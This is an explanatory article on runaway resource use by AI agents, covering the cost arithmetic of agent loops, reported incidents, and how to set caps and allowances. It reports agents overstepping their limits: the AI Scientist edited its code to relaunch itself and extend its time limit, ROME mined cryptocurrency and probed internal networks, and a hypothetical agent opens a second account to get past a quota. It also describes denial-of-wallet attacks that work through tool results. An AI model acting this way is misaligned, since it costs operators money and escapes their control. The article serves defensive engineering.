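# Preventing Runaway Resource Use in AI Systems: Caps, Monitoring, Kill Switches and Staged Release

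## What runaway resource use is and how it arises

Runaway resource use is a failure in which an AI system uses far more computing power, money or other scarce resources than its operator intended, and does not stop. It became an everyday engineering problem with the spread of agents, which are programs built around a language model that work through a task on their own, sometimes for hours, while charges accumulate. AI safety researchers had already argued that a capable enough system would tend to gather resources whatever its goal, since resources help with nearly everything. The usual protections are spending limits, monitoring, a way to shut the system down, and gradual release.

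Security engineers use the related term "unbounded consumption". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes it among the ten main risks for language-model applications in 2026, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The entry now centres on attackers who trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Runaway resource use is a broader concept because it can also arise without an attack.

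A resource here is anything scarce that a system can use up or acquire, such as tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for language models), computing time, memory, storage, network traffic, money, accounts or energy. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, lists charges for tokens, web searches ($10 per thousand), the containers in which code runs ($0.05 an hour beyond a free quota) and the running time of hosted agents ($0.08 an hour). Other resources never appear on the AI provider's bill. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that a single request to an agent can also start new cloud workloads, which someone else bills for.

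Resource use is runaway when it keeps growing or continuing beyond what the operator intended and will not end by itself in acceptable time. This does not depend on how much it costs. If a drug company plans to spend $40,000 on a week of agents screening compounds and spends that amount, the use is not runaway. A translation job that costs three times the estimate and then finishes is an overrun. An agent that spends two cents a minute on a job nobody needs any more, with nothing in its program that would ever end it, is a runaway, even though a month of it costs less than $900.

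High use is normal for agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models repair 500 real software faults, four times each, and found that this work took on the order of a thousand times more tokens than answering questions about code or chatting about it. Some of that use was waste. The most expensive runs on a given problem viewed and edited the same files more often, and the models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The gap was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models have no reliable way to recognise when a task is hopeless and stop. These runs did end, so they were not runaways, but a runaway could start with an agent that keeps working on a task it cannot solve.

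### How an agent works

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. It handles both as tokens, which are often fragments of words; in English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back. This repeats until the model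 returns a final answer.

The basic loop has no limit on the number of rounds, and the model's output determines when it ends. It usually ends soon. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) examined 153,951 model calls from ten months of everyday coding work by six people. One user instruction led to three to five calls at the median, but roughly 90 or 100 at the 99th percentile.

Agents can also start other agents. In the arrangement that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model divides up a task, gives the parts to worker models (sub-agents) and combines their results. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own growing prompt, and the user may never see how many there are. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) describes tasks designed to drain the budgets of scam operations run with language models. One such task, given to a supervisor with two workers and an auditor, used 866,520 tokens over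 200 model calls in 50 rounds. The auditor kept rejecting the work, and each rejection sent it through all four models again.

### Why cost outgrows the number of steps

The model keeps no memory between calls, so its input on each call has to include the earlier conversation. Some providers can store the history, which saves resending it, but the model still processes the earlier text and the provider still charges for it.

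Suppose each step adds k tokens and the agent resends the full context. The first step sends k tokens, the second 2k, and step n sends nk. The total input over n steps is then

k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2.

With k = 2,000, a run of 50 steps uses 2.55 million input tokens and a run of 200 steps uses 40.2 million. Limiting steps is therefore a poor way to limit tokens, because raising the step limit from 50 to 200 allows almost sixteen times the input. Half of the 40.2 million falls in the last 59 steps, so stopping a long run saves many tokens even late in its course.

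Real sessions begin with a block of instructions that differs in size from later additions. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a starting prompt of P tokens and tool results of T tokens each, which gives a total of N·P + T·N(N−1)/2 tokens for N calls. Setting both P and T to k gives the simpler formula. Logged sessions also contain far more old text than new at each step. In TraceLab, a separate collection of coding sessions that Zhang and Cao used to check their own data, the median step carried 126,180 tokens of old text and 857 of new.

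Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. A model computes intermediate results as it processes text, and the provider can save those for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. In OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price for the default lifetime, and reading it back costs a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price, depending on the model. Anthropic's standard rates are 1.25 times the normal price for writing and a tenth for reading, with cheaper reads on some models.

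The following table shows what the example above would cost at Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 if all the earlier text were in the cache at every step. It excludes the cost of the model's output.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $5.10 | $0.74 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $20.20 | $2.48 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $80.40 | $8.96 |

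Caching lowers the price of rereading old text, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of steps, rising about twelvefold from 50 steps to 200. At these rates, rereading old text costs more than adding new text once a run passes 26 steps. On the models where a cached token costs only a fortieth of the normal price, that point comes after about 100 steps. Bolin writes that cache hits make running the model linear rather than quadratic, but he is referring to the computation that the provider avoids repeating, and the provider still charges for every cached token. When Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of the work, even at the discounted price.

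The discount applies only to text that matches from the beginning of the prompt. In agents that rearrange their context at each turn, the reused share falls to 1% or lower, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). Caches also expire. In the TraceLab sessions, the mean cached share of a step fell from 96% after pauses of under a minute to 17% after pauses of more than an hour.

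The quadratic growth eventually stops because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Many agents compact the conversation before they reach it, replacing the history with a summary. This limits the largest single prompt, but *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that a compaction threshold does not bound the total over a run. In another of the token-draining tasks in *Your Token Is Gone*, an agent that had to keep rewriting and criticising its own program used only 6,976 tokens in its first five rounds. From round 15 on, every call reached the 32,768-token limit, and by round 50 the total was 1.33 million. Once calls reach the limit, token use per round is flat, and the total grows linearly until the run stops.

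Exponential growth needs something that multiplies, such as agents that start other agents. If each agent starts two more, the tenth generation has 1,024 members. When a single agent adds a steady amount at each step, its input tokens grow more slowly than that, so "exponential growth", the term Bai and colleagues use, is too strong for this case.

### Four causes

By this arithmetic, a 200-step run is expensive, but it isn't a runaway if it finishes. A runaway needs something to keep it going, which can happen for four distinct reasons. The examples below are invented; there are enough real incidents to cover separately.

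The simplest cause of runaway resource use is a fault. For example, an agent might download a supplier's invoices every Friday night. One week the supplier changes its login page, the download fails, and the agent keeps retrying because nobody set a limit on retries. At three attempts a minute and five cents an attempt, by Monday morning, 60 hours later, it has made 10,800 attempts and spent $540 without downloading any invoices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes similar loops that cost thousands of dollars before an operator noticed. The spending serves no purpose of the system's, and it ends once an engineer repairs the fault.

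In other cases, nothing malfunctions, but the objective rewards using more resources. For example, a consultancy might score its research agent by the number of sources behind each report and keep whichever version scores best. Because there is always another source to read, after a few months the firm would end up with an agent that reads until something stops it. Engineers would find no bug, because the agent is doing what the score rewards, so the firm would need to change the score.

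Resource use can also run away when the objective doesn't mention resources. Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to finish a set of simulations by Friday and gives it access to a cloud account. More machines improve its chance of finishing on time, so it rents twenty. When it reaches the account's quota, it opens a second account, and after Friday it keeps the machines in case someone wants the results checked. Gaining resources because they help with some other goal is called instrumental resource acquisition. Whether capable systems would generally do this is a disputed theoretical question. Unlike the consultancy's agent, this one has no reward for resource use that could be removed, and a spending limit is an obstacle to its goal.

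Finally, an outsider may deliberately cause runaway use. For example, a shop might put an agent on its website to answer customers' questions, and a rival might write a script that opens thousands of chats, each asking the agent to compare every product with every other, and the shop would have to pay for the computing. Security researchers call this denial of wallet, by analogy with the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails. The term comes from serverless computing, in which customers pay for each request that arrives.

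Such an attacker can exploit agents in a new way, because tool results stay in the context. Zhang and colleagues studied tools that return a long, plausible answer and suggest a further check. Every later call then processes that answer again. In the worst of 243 test runs across six model families, the total input processed was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless one. An attacker would need many sessions or much longer ones to do serious damage, but the victim pays for all of it and the attacker needs no access to the victim's account.

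The causes can combine. For instance, a hostile tool may work by triggering a retry fault. An operator who sees a steeply rising bill will often not know at first which cause is responsible.

### When the safeguards act

The four main safeguards act at different times. Staged rollout comes before wide use. The operator gives a new system a small share of the work and increases that share only after the system has met stated conditions. A cap limits how much of a resource the system may use, and a strict cap blocks any action that would exceed the limit. Monitoring takes place during the run, when a program or a person checks what the system has done and used so far. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the system that halts it and withdraws its access to resources once a person or program has decided that the run must end.

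How much each safeguard helps depends on the cause of the runaway use. A $20 cap would have stopped the invoice agent after 400 attempts, a little over two hours into its weekend run. The same cap on the laboratory's cloud account would not have limited the second account.

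## What has gone wrong so far

Many cases of runaway resource use become public because someone complains about a bill. Khan collected 110 complaints and related reports from the issue trackers (public lists of reported faults and feature requests) of 21 open-source projects for building and running agents. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. In 28 others, a maintainer acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for a control that didn't exist, and 5 are borderline.

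### A catalogue of budget overruns

Khan started with agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) and either offered a budget or token limit or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched their issue trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found 167 candidates. Khan kept those that included a loss in dollars or tokens, explained how the failure happened, or showed that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem.

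A second person then independently labelled the entries as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' comments or feature requests. The two sets of labels matched well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the labels but not the headline count of 63, which comes from a separate editorial grouping. The labels mark 82 entries as bugs, and readers cannot recover the grouping by filtering the public data file.

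Khan also sorted all 110 entries by what went wrong.

| Group | Entries | Projects | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | The agent keeps repeating a step that fails |
| Poor cost visibility | 22 | 9 | The operator cannot see the cost, or sees a wrong figure |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 | The prompt keeps getting longer |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 | Stored data multiplies |
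| No budget feature | 12 | 6 | The software has no working limit on total spending |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Several agents draw on one budget at once and together exceed it |
| Ignored settings | 6 | 3 | The software silently drops settings meant for the model provider |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | Media files inflate the prompt |

These counts are rough because the two raters often disagreed about which group an entry belonged to. For example, a retry loop that fills the prompt with error messages could fit under either retry loops or growing context. The raters' agreement was 0.44, and they were reliable only on cost visibility (0.78) and media (0.65). Khan calls the groups exploratory. The table is weak evidence that retry loops are the most common failure, though it is good evidence that each kind occurs.

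Some failures began in features meant to help. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because the agent got stuck in a loop while compacting the conversation. A second report of the same fault cites at least ten other reports, all from August to December 2025. In Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, the component that observes the agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single call, so monitoring itself became a major expense.

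The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, although Khan writes that loops can cost thousands of dollars. That loss came from one user and dominates the total.

Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. Maintainers often fixed the fault quickly, sometimes on the same day, but only after a user had run into it. This is partly because Khan looked at filed issues, and users whose spending limits work have little reason to file one. Still, the finding shows that these projects were learning about such faults from people who had already lost money.

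The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, and Khan does not claim that it can. It is a convenience sample of public, English-language reports. Three in ten come from the LangChain family of tools, and none come from closed products such as Cursor. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget words and found possible cases in 12. However, Khan coded these cases alone and had evidence from the full discussion for fewer than half of them. The dates in the main catalogue are also inconsistent. Khan describes collecting 109 entries in the summer and autumn of 2025 but dates 15 of the 110 to 2026.

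### Unexpected bills

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased his chats, and the agent reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home. He wasn't checking it because his connection abroad was poor. He had never set a limit on automatic top-ups, and nearly a hundred of them brought the bill to just under $500. When he asked Codex what had happened, it replied that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally". A model's explanation of an earlier run is weak evidence, so the cause of the loop remains uncertain.

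Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a weekend of coding with Claude, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. His account bought more tokens automatically, in steps of $1,000, and he didn't have the spending limits that many of his staff have. But this sounds more like overspending than a runaway agent, because Jenkins was directing the agent himself and attributes some of the cost to it drifting from the task while he chatted with it.

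An agent that can rent servers can run up a much larger bill. On 9 May 2026, an agent sent a request to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise with the technologies that connect the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent's user wanted an index of the network within about a week, before a key for Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expired.

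InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent that had full access to its operator's AWS account. The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other services, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity in case something failed. It then submitted the same setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. A day later the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

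This bill arose because the agent's plan was far too large for a hobby network and the agent then built it more than once. A limit on repeated submissions would have prevented the duplicates, but the original plan would still have been wasteful.

The story traces back to Lan Tian's post, and there are some reasons to be cautious about it. One member of the network thought the agent's first message didn't read like an agent's and suspected a scam. The post also has sections headed "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", so members of the network may have deliberately added to the cost.

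Another AWS customer received a surprise bill of about $30,000 for using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that provides models from several companies. The newsletter Last Week in AWS gives two reasons why the charges went unnoticed. They passed through AWS Marketplace, where AWS sells other companies' products, and AWS's alarm for unusual spending did not cover them, so it would have given no warning even if it was switched on, whatever caused the spending. Promotional credits also hid the cost for weeks before an invoice arrived. On 19 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the alarm now covers Claude and other companies' models on Bedrock.

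Theft can produce a similar bill. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency, which normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that it expected to cost less than $100. Thieves can profit faster from stolen access to a language model than from hijacked cloud servers, because they can resell the model's output directly instead of, for example, spending time mining cryptocurrency.

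The larger reported figures have weaker support. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that hit a corrupted entry while reconciling a financial firm's accounts. The agent kept trying to correct the entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Churchill's version is third-hand, since he credits a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant by way of the news site Help Net Security. The average is about $3.30 a call, which would buy more than 1.6 million input tokens at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 price used earlier. That is a lot for one language-model call, though the calls may have gone to some other paid service. An often repeated story about a $47,000 loop rests on one engineer's own account.

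### Research systems that took more than they were given

In the cases so far, the agents spent money through accounts their operators had given them access to. Two research systems, however, used resources in ways their developers had not allowed.

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that used language models to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Sakana reported that in one run the system changed its code so that the program kept relaunching itself. In other runs, experiments took longer than the time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The system's job was to edit code until an experiment worked, and the time limit was in code it could edit, so this behavior doesn't require any wish for more resources.

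*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the other system, an agent model called ROME, was trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were breaking security rules. The alerts included attempts to reach internal parts of the network, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computing to earn digital coins.

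The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that led to it. The agent had also used some of the graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The first warning came from the firewall rather than from the training curves, the graphs developers use to track how well a model is learning.

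The developers don't report what share of the GPUs the mining used, how much it cost, or whether it earned anything.

The account also comes from the developers' investigation of their own system. The matching times and the logs are good evidence that the agent's actions led to the mining, since an unrelated intruder would be unlikely to act only during those episodes. They are much weaker evidence of why the agent did it. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that it served some other goal. But they also report that the tasks didn't require mining, and it is hard to see how digital coins would have raised the agent's score. The model might, for example, have been reproducing something from its training data, which the timing of the alerts cannot rule out.

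In response, the developers built training data on security, staying within human instructions and being open about actions. That addresses the model's behaviour, but a control outside the model caught the mining, and the developers had not expected to need that control for this purpose.

### How common runaway sessions are

The available survey of how common overruns are comes from Cognizant (2026), an IT services company that has a commercial interest in the subject because it markets software for controlling AI costs. Between 27 August and 5 September 2026, it questioned 250 managers responsible for technology spending in the United States, Britain and India, all at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. In 97% of these companies, at least one agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity.

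That number is less alarming than it sounds, because a company that ran a million sessions would count even if only one went slightly over. Many of these sessions were probably overruns that finished by themselves. It is more useful to know that 36% reported runaway sessions with a material effect on their budget or operations, though we can't tell from the survey how many sessions that involved.

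Only 32% of the companies had breakers that automatically stop an agent when it loops or keeps retrying, the least common safeguard in the survey. Fewer than half (46%) had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in. If these figures are roughly right, many large companies lack a direct protection against the kind of loop that makes up the largest group in Khan's catalogue. Cognizant also found that 72% had gone over budget on AI projects, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove runaway agents were responsible.

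### What the cases share

Most of the agents had standing permission to use more resources, so nobody had to approve the next $5 or the next server. Albergotti and Jenkins had approved automatic payments in advance, the DN42 operator had handed over an entire cloud account, and ROME was training on servers with GPUs already available. The harm came from the number or size of the agents' actions. Most were ordinary, such as reading data or starting a machine, and would have looked reasonable to anyone checking them one at a time.

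People also found out late, usually from a payment. Part of the delay is technical. According to InfoQ, AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts rely on that data. But AWS's activity log records the start of a new server within minutes. If the DN42 agent spent its $6,531 evenly over a day, each hour of delay cost about $270, and an operator who had acted on the activity log within ten minutes would have lost about $45.

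Part of the delay also comes from how companies divide up the work. Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint, quoted in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*, points out that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work. ROME's mining set off a security alarm because it looked like an attack, but Albergotti's agent was sending normal requests to OpenAI from a paying customer's computer, which would not have triggered a firewall.

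## Estimating how much a task should use

The DN42 agent spent more than $6,500 on a job that members of the network thought a $5 server could do. If the operator had made that estimate first, even a $50 limit would have been generous. Such an estimate is an allowance, the amount of each resource that an operator judges sufficient for a task. To set one, the operator needs to know which resources the agent can reach and how much similar tasks normally use.

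### Listing what an agent can reach

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's resource use into an internal budget, mostly the tokens its model generates, and an external budget, such as the money, time and stock that its actions commit. The external part is easier to overlook because it depends on what the agent's tools and passwords permit. A good way to find it is to list every tool, password and key the agent holds, along with what one use consumes, what it can create, and what the new thing can consume. For example, an agent with a cloud key can create a server, which can run another agent, which can call a model of its own.

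For the laboratory agent described earlier, which has a cloud account and a set of simulations to finish by Friday, the list might look like this:

| Resource | How the agent gets it | What to count | Can it outlast the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Calls to the model | Tokens, including those of sub-agents | No |
| Paid data services | Search and data tools | Calls, at each tool's price | No |
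| Servers | The cloud key | Number and hours | Yes |
| Storage | The cloud key | Gigabytes and months | Yes |
| Sub-agents | A built-in tool, or a program on a rented server | Number running at once | Yes |
| Accounts | A web browser and an email address | Number | Yes |

Anything that can outlast the run needs an expiry date as well as a limit on how many there can be, since stopping the agent will not stop the charges for it. Sub-agents should draw on their parent's allowance. Otherwise an agent could get ten times the allowance by splitting its job among ten sub-agents. Mint reports that some agents already build their own agents, which pushes costs up further.

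The software around the model also makes calls that the user never sees, such as those that summarise a conversation. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* examined 24 hours of records from three agents in commercial use, including 35,037 coding sessions, and found that these calls added substantially to resource use. An operator who counts only the visible conversation will therefore set the allowance too low.

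All resource use can be converted to money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the token charges to the number of calls to each tool multiplied by its price. This works well for comparing agents, but a single total would miss a second cloud account, which costs nothing to open. Separate limits for each resource avoid this problem. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), for example, sets a basic allowance of 393,216 output tokens for an agent's attempt at a task and also limits model calls, tool calls and elapsed time.

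### Measuring normal use

Token use varies widely between tasks. Among the 500 software repairs that Bai and colleagues studied, the one that used the most tokens took about seven million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Human judgements of difficulty predicted token use only weakly. Of the repairs that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour.

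Use also varies when an agent repeats the same task. In Bai and colleagues' data, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in the most extreme case it used 30 times as many tokens. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran Claude Code 660 times on 33 programming tasks, with ten runs per task on a tidy version of the code and ten on a messy one. In each set of ten, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. On one task, ten runs on identical code used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

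These two studies agree quite closely. Suppose token use across repeated runs is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The largest and smallest of ten draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, and those of four draws are about 2.1 apart. A ratio of 2.5 between the largest and smallest of ten runs and a ratio of 2 for four runs then both imply a log standard deviation of roughly 0.3. At that spread, only one run in 100 would use more than about twice the median. An operator whose agent does the same job every night can therefore set a fairly tight allowance, but an agent whose tasks vary needs a looser one.

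An average hides the legitimate high-usage runs that an allowance has to accommodate. Before comparing averages, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped runs more than 50% away from the median of their set, which removed 9.7% of the runs. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an operator who did the same when setting an allowance would discard those high-usage runs.

Forecasting each task separately helps only a little before the run starts. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) trained a forecasting program on past runs, drawn from a collection of 11,712 runs by six models. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, the program's forecasts at the start missed by 144,000 tokens on average, compared with 179,000 for guessing the median of past runs. The program also gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. At the start, they contained it 82% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the ranges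 agents gave for their own usage.

The forecasts improved once the run was under way. Updated ranges contained the true figure 91.2% of the time and were about half as wide. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a limit that followed the forecast, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than with a fixed limit, and just as many of them reached their recorded end. However, the replay did not measure whether the agents had solved their tasks.

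Baselines also go out of date. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding agent and found that token use rose while the success rate stayed flat. Newer releases made 18% more model calls on average. An operator who keeps last year's allowance after a software update may end up stopping normal work.

### Choosing an allowance from a distribution

Suppose that an agent handles a mixture of tasks and that its use is log-normal, with a median of 100,000 tokens and a log standard deviation of 1. The allowance at a given percentile is then

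100,000 × e^z,

where z is the number of standard deviations at which a bell curve reaches that percentile. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.33 and the allowance is 1.02 million tokens. A cap there stops one legitimate run in 100.

Whether that is too many depends on the costs of a wrongly stopped run and a runaway. Suppose each wrongly stopped run wastes $10 in tokens and staff time, tokens cost $2 per million, and there are five runaways for every 1,000 legitimate runs. Suppose also that each runaway continues until it reaches the cap.

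| Cap at percentile | Allowance (million tokens) | Legitimate runs stopped per 1,000 | Cost of stopped work | Cost of five runaways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.52 | 50 | $500 | $5 | $505 |
| 99th | 1.02 | 10 | $100 | $10 | $110 |
| 99.9th | 2.20 | 1 | $10 | $22 | $32 |
| 99.99th | 4.12 | 0.1 | $1 | $41 | $42 |

In general, if L is the cost of a wrongly stopped run, q the number of runaways per legitimate run, p the price per token and F(c) the share of legitimate runs that need no more than c tokens, the expected cost of a cap at c is

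L·(1 − F(c)) + q·p·c.

Raising the cap slightly lets some tasks finish that would otherwise have been stopped, but it also lets each runaway use slightly more tokens. The best cap is where these two effects cancel out, which in this example is about 2.4 million tokens, or 24 times the median. A very loose cap can therefore still be useful, because its main purpose is to prevent unlimited losses.

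The best token cap changes if a runaway task does more than use tokens. If a looping task also rented $500 worth of servers for every million tokens it used, the total cost would be about $1,800 with a cap at the 95th percentile and $5,500 with one at the 99.9th. The operator could lower the token cap to the 95th percentile, which would stop 50 good runs in every 1,000, but a separate limit on servers would be much cheaper.

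Caps also stop a larger share of jobs when each job consists of many runs. If a job needs 50 separate runs, each capped at the 99th percentile, there is a 39% chance that at least one will hit its cap.

Real data can have a much longer tail than the log-normal curve. For the Claude sessions in *TraceLab* (2026), the new text added per step had a median of 857 tokens and a 90th percentile of 5,342. A log-normal curve through those two points puts the 99th percentile at about 24,000, but the actual figure was 232,206. Reading a high percentile from past runs is therefore safer than calculating it from a curve, but it takes many runs. An operator needs about 300 to be 95% sure that the largest one exceeds the true 99th percentile, and about 3,000 for the 99.9th. Someone launching a new agent won't have that many, and would do better to start with a rough limit and have a person review each run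 that reaches it.

Time limits should be set the same way. In *CacheWise* (2026), real Claude Code sessions lasted a median of 36 minutes but more than 2.6 hours in the tail, so a one-hour limit would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

### What a tight allowance costs in performance

The main objection to tight allowances is that models often do better with more computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system kept producing better solutions as its budget rose. This suggests that a cap of one million tokens would somewhat reduce the quality of difficult, open-ended work.

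However, the gains slowed. The study measured them in Elo points, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best adds exactly 400 points, because the best result is ten times as likely to come from the larger group. Longer sessions eventually gained less than this for each tenfold increase in tokens. Past that point, starting several fresh sessions gains more than extending one, so a modest allowance per run, with enough total budget for several runs, can be better than a single large allowance.

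Making several attempts at a task and keeping the best one works only if there is a way to recognise it. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by vote or consensus made almost no difference to the model's score. Using the answer key to choose the best run added 4.5 points. Software with a good set of tests has something like an answer key, but a research report usually doesn't.

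On tasks with a right answer, using more tokens often soon stops improving results. In *InfoOrgBench*, raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort increased token use by 12% and lowered the score by 1.0 point, a difference within the range of chance. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two fairly small models did best on competition mathematics with 12,000 tokens and got worse with more.

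*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with five models in four domains. Most improved at first and then levelled off or declined, partly because the lengthening history led them to abandon correct answers. But this experiment forced agents to keep working until the budget ran out. A generous allowance only permits further work, so it would probably do less harm than these results suggest.

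The objection is strong for open-ended work in which a better solution is always possible, but fairly weak for routine tasks. Many runs that exceed a cap at the 99th percentile would have failed anyway, since agents tend to use the most tokens on problems they cannot solve.

### Telling agents their budget

An agent that knows its allowance could plan around it. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this by showing search agents how many searches and page visits they had used and how many remained, with brief advice on how to ration them. With up to 100 searches and 100 page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard web-research questions rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, although several gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

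With a limit of 10 uses, the informed agent scored 12.8%, about the same as the uninformed agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31.3% less. When both had a limit of 10, however, the informed agent spent more than the uninformed one (6.8 cents a question against 5.2) and scored higher (12.8% against 10.3%). The information led it to search slightly more and visit nearly twice as many pages. The information improved the agent's planning, but it doesn't protect an operator who has set the limit too high.

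Telling an agent its budget and costs does not guarantee that it will stay within the budget. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a strict budget and tools with different prices, and told them the cost after every call. Strong models still often overspent through repeated retries and fruitless exploration. More advanced reasoning models complied better, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed.

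Their solution is a separate program that checks each paid call before the agent makes it. The program simulates the rest of the agent's plan and divides the price of each call by the chance that the call will work, so a $1 call with a 25% chance of success counts as $4. If the total exceeds the remaining budget, the program blocks the call and the agent has to plan again. This way, the limit doesn't depend on the agent to limit its own spending. The section on enforcing a cap explains such limits.

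Agents are also poor at estimating what they will need. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting a task, the predictions were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

Lin and colleagues asked five models for new estimates at every turn of recorded runs and let them declare the task impossible. Stopping a run at the first such declaration would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That could be a good trade for an operator who pays for many hopeless runs. But the declarations usually came late. On runs that ended in failure, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

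## Designing objectives that do not reward unlimited use

An agent that knows its budget may still use all of it if its objective rewards using more. An objective is the measure that developers use to train a system, or that a program uses to choose between actions. The consultancy described earlier scored its research agent by the number of sources behind each report, so the millionth source was worth as much as the first.

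If an agent's score rises with every extra unit of a resource it uses, then no amount is best, and an agent that maximises the score has no reason to stop. This is true even when returns diminish. For example, if each source the agent reads adds half as much to its score as the one before, the total never reaches twice the value of the first source, but reading one more always raises it slightly.

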